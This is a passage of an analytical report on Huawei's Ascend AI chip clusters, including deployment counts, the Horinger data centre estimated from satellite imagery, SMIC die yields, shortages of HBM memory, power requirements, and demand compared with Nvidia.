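Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software ecosystem already mature, but their tests show one remaining difficulty. Huawei sells the 950 in many variants, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because only a fraction of its dies and memory stacks meet the full specification. The chip they tested has 56 vector cores. When they divided a memory test into 56 parts, each read took 182 nanoseconds. With 64 parts, each read took 391 nanoseconds, apparently because the last eight parts had to wait for a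 second round. A kernel tuned for one variant can therefore run much more slowly on another.

### What carries over to a 4,096-chip optical machine

The inference results should carry over best. Decode depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the Ascend 960DT's specified bandwidth is 2.4 times the 950DT's. If V4.1 Flash ran faster in the same proportion, each chip would produce about 17,800 tokens a second, almost exactly what the competing chip achieved in DeepSeek's data. This estimate is optimistic because the links between chips improve by only about 10%. Nvidia's customers will also be using Rubin by then.

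Reading remote memory may also take only slightly longer on a larger cluster. Reads across two layers of switches took 2.1 to 2.5 microseconds on the 384-chip machine, and 陶 gives a round trip of 3 microseconds for the 1,024-chip Atlas 950. Huawei therefore expects almost three times as many chips to add less than a microsecond.

The training result needs more adjustment. The 910B doesn't support FP8, so the Pangu Team's 30% is a share of a 16-bit peak, whereas the 960E's 8 EFLOPS is an FP8 figure. Some parts of a model usually have to stay in 16-bit formats to keep training stable. If a quarter of the operations ran in those formats at half the speed, the same efficiency would be 24% of the FP8 peak. The 960 also performs about 900 FP8 operations in the time it takes to move one byte over its links, compared with 500 for the 950DT, so communication will be harder to overlap with computation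 than on the previous generation.

The optical links are the least tested part. DeepSeek's 128 chips would fit in two cabinets at the Atlas 950's density, and the 384-chip machine used ordinary pluggable modules, so results from neither can be used to estimate how often thousands of Hi-ONE engines would interrupt a weeks-long training run. DeepSeek may provide some of the missing evidence, since 赵 reports that several sources say it will train its next model on the next generation of Ascend chips.

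## What has been built, and what limits building more

Huawei says it has delivered more than 1,000 SuperPoDs of the 384-chip generation. It is also deploying a cluster of 256,000 newer chips, about half the size it planned in 2025, at a site it hasn't named. China has enough electricity for a cluster of a million chips, but Huawei can't yet make that many suitable chips. The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At the rate estimated for 2026, Chinese factories would need more than twelve years to supply Huawei with enough for a million Ascend 960s.

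### More than 1,000 SuperPoDs

In September 2025 Xu said that Huawei had deployed over 300 Atlas 900 SuperPoDs at more than 20 customers, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”* (李, 2026) reports that the count was above 750 by July 2026. Two months later it was above 1,000, though Huawei's executives describe that figure differently. Wang said the machines were "deployed", according to *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026), while Xu said "delivered" in the transcript that 母 published. A machine can sit at a customer's site for months between delivery and deployment.

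At 384 chips each, 1,000 SuperPoDs hold 384,000 Ascend 910Cs. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts sales of the 910C at 907,000 by the end of March 2026, so SuperPoDs would account for about two-fifths of them, which is plausible.

The recent pace is harder to believe, because adding 250 machines in two months would take 48,000 chips a month, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 36,000 910Cs a month in 2026. Huawei may have used chips from stock, or the July figure may already have been out of date.

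Neither Wang nor Xu gave a count for the Atlas 950. Huawei's product page lists it with either 64 or 1,024 chips, so some of the "SuperPoDs" in commercial use could be single cabinets. The clearest outside evidence that customers run these chips is data from DeepSeek's live traffic, collected on a system with 128 of them.

### Horinger, seen from above

Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres and the Huawei site that outsiders have studied most closely. Cottier and Bye of Epoch AI estimated its capacity from satellite images. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units outside a building show how much equipment it can support. They excluded one of the campus's three zones, where the buildings have too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. They estimated that the four finished buildings in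 the other two zones can support 286 MW of computing equipment.

To find out which buildings were running, Epoch AI looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured traces left by turning fans, which appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments. Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI's report, puts their power at 170 MW, after allowing for a report that only about 76% of the racks in the area are occupied. Epoch AI expects the fourth building to start in December.

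Satellite images can't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. This gave 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910B. They converted these into H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's specified processing power relative to Nvidia's H100. A 910C counts as 0.76. The estimated total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

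Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The uncertainty about Horinger alone means the share could be anywhere from 3 to 12%, but even at 12%, Colossus 2 would have about eight times as much computing power.

Cottier and Bye blame US export controls, which have left Huawei's chips less powerful and less efficient than Nvidia's. By a rough calculation, if Horinger used its 170 MW to run Rubin GPUs, with as many per megawatt as in Nvidia's 100 MW example, it would do about seven times as many 8-bit operations per second and reach roughly half of Colossus 2's capacity.

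The other half comes from the size of the site. Huawei has spread its chips widely, and Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger had only 11% of all the 910Cs sold. Huawei could have built a much larger site with the chips it had already made if it and its customers had wanted to put them in one place.

Horinger will grow slowly. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100-equivalents and 351 MW at the campus in early 2028, when a building for up to 100,000 Ascend 950 chips should open. According to one report, the campus could eventually have 50 buildings, but nobody has confirmed that expansion.

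### Where is the 256,000-chip cluster?

On 17 September 2026, Huawei said in its release on Peerium (Media OutReach Newswire) that an Atlas 950 SuperCluster with 256,000 cards was "already being deployed". The summary of Xu's round table that day describes it as "being deployed and tested". A year earlier, Huawei had announced a SuperCluster of over 500,000 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei launches new SuperPoDs and SuperClusters at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025). In July 2026, 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026) still gave the larger number as the design's limit.

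Huawei named no site or customer in either account. TechRadar's *Huawei just dropped a major AI chip surprise* lists Gui'an, Wuhu and Inner Mongolia as places where Huawei Cloud has large clusters, and any of them might be the location. Horinger is unlikely, because its building for Ascend 950 chips isn't due until 2028.

A finished cluster should be easy to spot because of its size. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, so 256,000 of them would be about 128,000 H100-equivalents, 1.6 times Horinger's current total. Huawei lists a 64-chip cabinet at about 100 kW on its product page, so the 4,000 cabinets would need about 400 MW, more than twice what Horinger uses. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other campuses likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: Huawei's at Wuhu and one at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia that belongs to the data-centre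 company VNET.

The chip supply also suggests that most of the cluster did not yet exist in September. Liao said that clusters of this size are for training, which suggests that this one would use the 950DT. Xu said that volume supply of 950DT machines would begin only at the end of the year or early in 2027. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of the 950DT chips in all of 2026, so one cluster would take 80% of them.

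Most likely, Huawei has installed a first part of the cluster and is testing it. It may also have divided the chips among several sites, which would make them harder to spot and weaken the claim that they form one machine. So far, the only accounts of the cluster come from Huawei.

Sugon, another Chinese company, is also building at this scale. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes Sugon's Dawning 8000, a 100,000-card cluster shown at the same July conference as the Atlas 950.

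### Who makes the chips

SMIC now makes the processor dies for Ascend chips, but SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that TSMC had supplied 2.9 million earlier dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. TSMC's dies could have covered all the 910Cs shipped in 2025 and about 400,000 more. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 in 2026. If these estimates are right, the foreign dies are running out at about the same time as the foreign memory.

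SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3, a 7-nanometre-class process. It gets far fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC gets from an equivalent process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, compared with about three at TSMC, so a decision to make more chips takes most of a year to have any effect.

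The usual formula for yield shows why Huawei made the 950's dies smaller. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without one is

e^(−DA)

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the die. SMIC doesn't publish *D*. With an assumed value of 0.3, a 665 mm² die like the 910C's has a yield of 14% and a 400 mm² die like the 950's has a yield of 30%. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer, so SMIC gets about 43 good ones instead of 11.

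Epoch AI expects 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At two dies per chip and 43 good dies per wafer, they would need about 50,000 wafers, or just over 4,000 a month. Tom's Hardware describes a plan to raise SMIC's 7 and 5 nm output fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of 20,000. Ascend would use about a fifth of that starting capacity, or about three-fifths if the yield were only 10%.

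SMIC could therefore probably make more Ascend dies without waiting for new factories. SemiAnalysis says SMIC has given Ascend a relatively small share of its capacity because phone processors, which have smaller dies, are better business.

### Why memory is scarcer

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, the same number that the Wall Street Journal reported as Huawei's own expectation. Epoch AI built the estimate up from the memory available for each type of chip:

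| Chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

CXMT is China's largest memory maker and XMC is a smaller one. Only 16% of the chips, those in the third row, have Chinese HBM. The 950PR avoids the problem by using memory that is easier to get. That memory has less than half the bandwidth of the 950DT's, so the 950PR is much less suitable for training and for generating text.

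Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Most of the stacks from Samsung are an older type that doesn't fit the 950DT, so Huawei can use them only to make more 910Cs.

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI assumes a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, which means much of the increase during 2026 will reach customers in 2027.

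Memory is already affecting what Huawei sells. Huawei promised 144 GB for the 950DT in its roadmap, but the Atlas 950's product page lists 96 GB per chip. With 96 GB per chip, a 1,024-chip machine has 98 TB of HBM instead of 147 TB.

Huawei's computing power is also growing more slowly than its chip production. Epoch AI counts the 1.5 million chips as 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.59 each. By the same measure, the 653,000 910Cs of 2025 came to nearly 500,000, and that year's older chips added a little more. Production is nearly doubling while computing power grows by around two-thirds, because the 950 has smaller dies and rates lower than the 910C.

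Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in H100-equivalents, or 6% at the extremes of its confidence intervals. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) gives the same gap as a factor of roughly 25.

### What the largest machines would use up

The table compares Huawei's machines with Epoch AI's production estimates for 2026. The last column compares the machines' HBM with what CXMT and XMC can supply to Huawei that year, about 23 PB (enough for 240,000 chips with 96 GB each). The machines' HBM totals are based on an assumed 96 GB per chip for the Atlas 950 and 288 GB for the Atlas 960.

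| | Chips | Share of all Ascend chips | Compared with 950DT output | Compared with Chinese HBM supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 5% |
| Atlas 960 as planned in 2025 | 15,488 | 1% | 5% | 19% |
| Atlas 950 SuperCluster now being deployed | 256,000 | 17% | 80% | 107% |
| Atlas 960 SuperCluster | 1 million | 67% | 3.1 years' output | 12.5 years' supply |

The 15,488-chip machine would need as many chips as Huawei produces in less than four days, counting every type, but most of those chips are unsuitable. Its HBM would take about ten weeks of Chinese supply. Huawei could therefore build several machines of that size a year if customers ordered them, though each would leave less memory for everyone else.

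One Ascend 960 has about the FP8 speed of an H100, so a million-chip cluster would have about a million H100-equivalents of computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output with Chinese HBM alone to reach about that much per year in 2028, so the cluster would take about a full year of that production.

### Power

Huawei hasn't published the power use of the Atlas 960E, so an estimate for a million chips must be based on other machines. The Atlas 950 uses 100 kW per cabinet, which comes to 1.6 kW per chip, or 1.6 GW for a million. Epoch AI's projection for the new building at Horinger implies about 1.8 GW for the same number. A million Ascend 960s could need up to 3.1 GW if they use as much energy per operation as the Atlas 950's cabinet figure suggests. Adding 20% for cooling and other losses gives a total of roughly 1.9 to 3.7 GW.

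National electricity supply is not what stops Huawei from building a million-chip cluster. Running all year, such a cluster would use between 17 and 32 TWh, or 0.17 to 0.32% of the roughly 10,000 TWh China uses annually. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how the country's rapid construction of power plants could narrow its gap with the United States in AI.

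Supplying enough power to one site is harder. Liao told journalists that most Chinese data centres draw on the national grid, and that about 200,000 chips is a relatively conservative number for one campus's power system. At that size, a million chips would need five campuses. The links between them would be kilometres long or much longer, and the delay would prevent chips from using memory on another campus as if it were local.

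Huawei claims that Hi-ONE saves 550 kW per SuperPoD. Across the 244 SuperPoDs in a million-chip cluster, that adds up to 134 MW, only 4 to 7% of the cluster's total power.

### Demand is larger than supply

Xu said at the September round table that Huawei couldn't meet demand in China and therefore had no plans for a full expansion abroad. When journalists asked how Huawei would persuade Chinese laboratories to train on Ascend, he replied that the result would depend more on supply than on persuasion, and that Huawei was selling whatever it could make. He asked the companies in Huawei's supply chain to expand faster.

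According to Media OutReach Newswire, Xu said that demand was very strong in several countries, which were not named, and that Huawei was supplying limited quantities of chips abroad. A South Korean cloud company ordered 2,000 Ascend 950s, about half a day of Huawei's expected output for 2026, and further deals were under discussion in Russia and Malaysia, according to a market report in July. Nobody has officially confirmed the report.

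Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Tom's Hardware reports that the forecast is based on orders already received, including from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and that strong demand has raised the 950PR's price by about 20%. Revenue of $12 billion from 1.5 million chips would average $8,000 per chip. If the 320,000 950DTs sold for the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes, the other chips would average less than $5,000 each, which seems low. Huawei may be charging less for the 950DT or delivering fewer chips within the year. It also keeps many chips for its own data centres, such as Horinger, and these may not count as sales.

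Nvidia has almost disappeared from China's official market. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the spring of 2026 that "we have now dropped to zero" there. By May Nvidia had US licences to sell its H200 chips in China but hadn't shipped any. The US government required buyers to use the chips inside China, while the Chinese government had told Chinese companies to keep Nvidia hardware mostly for their operations abroad. Xu said Huawei's data showed that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, though he admitted that such data was hard to collect.

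Chinese companies still use Nvidia's chips, although Nvidia is absent from the sales figures. ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that these companies will have remote access to foreign cloud computing equal to about 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is larger than everything Huawei will make that year. Much of the demand that Huawei can't meet evidently goes to data centres outside China.

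### Can supply catch up?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls Huawei's gap with Nvidia virtually impossible to close, since even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. This is much more pessimistic than Epoch AI's estimate of almost 4%, but the two are compatible if the Council counts only what Huawei can make without foreign memory. On that basis, Epoch AI also finds a nearly 200-fold gap in 2026. The Council expects China's shortage to get worse because demand is growing quickly.

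Liao forecasts that six or seven Chinese laboratories will train models of 10 trillion parameters or more. If each wanted one cluster of 100,000 chips, which Wang calls the coming standard, they would need 600,000 to 700,000 training chips, about two years of 950DT production at the 2026 rate. DeepSeek alone is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster of 950DTs, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. At 1.6 kW per chip, a gigawatt would power about 640,000 of them.

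One reason for optimism is that production is growing quickly. Shipments rose by 59% in 2025 and should rise by almost 90% in 2026, and Huawei is adding two dedicated chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, counting only Huawei's Chinese supply.

Better design can also make up for chips that Huawei doesn't have. Yang Chaobin, who heads Huawei's ICT business, said at the September conference that UnifiedBus raises the MFU of a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35%. If so, the same chips do 75% more useful work, which would otherwise take another 75,000 chips at 20% MFU. This gain is smaller than the 2.75-fold one Wang presented, and it's unclear from the reports whether Yang's figures were simulated or measured.

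Epoch AI doubts that these improvements will be enough to catch Nvidia, because Nvidia is improving too. As Chinese memory becomes easier to get, Huawei's weaker chips become the main problem, since Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times in 2026 to 9 times in 2028. Huawei plans to address this with LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic, but it won't reach Ascend chips until 2030. Even if smugglers supplied ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

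Much of this disagreement is about whether Huawei can match Nvidia, which is harder than building the clusters it has announced. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in a year. That is less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but at that rate a million Ascend 960s would take Huawei only three or four weeks to make. On these estimates, Huawei can't supply a million-chip cluster in 2027, would need its whole year's output to supply one in 2028, and could treat one as an ordinary large order by the end of the decade if Chinese memory makers expand as fast as the scenario assumes.
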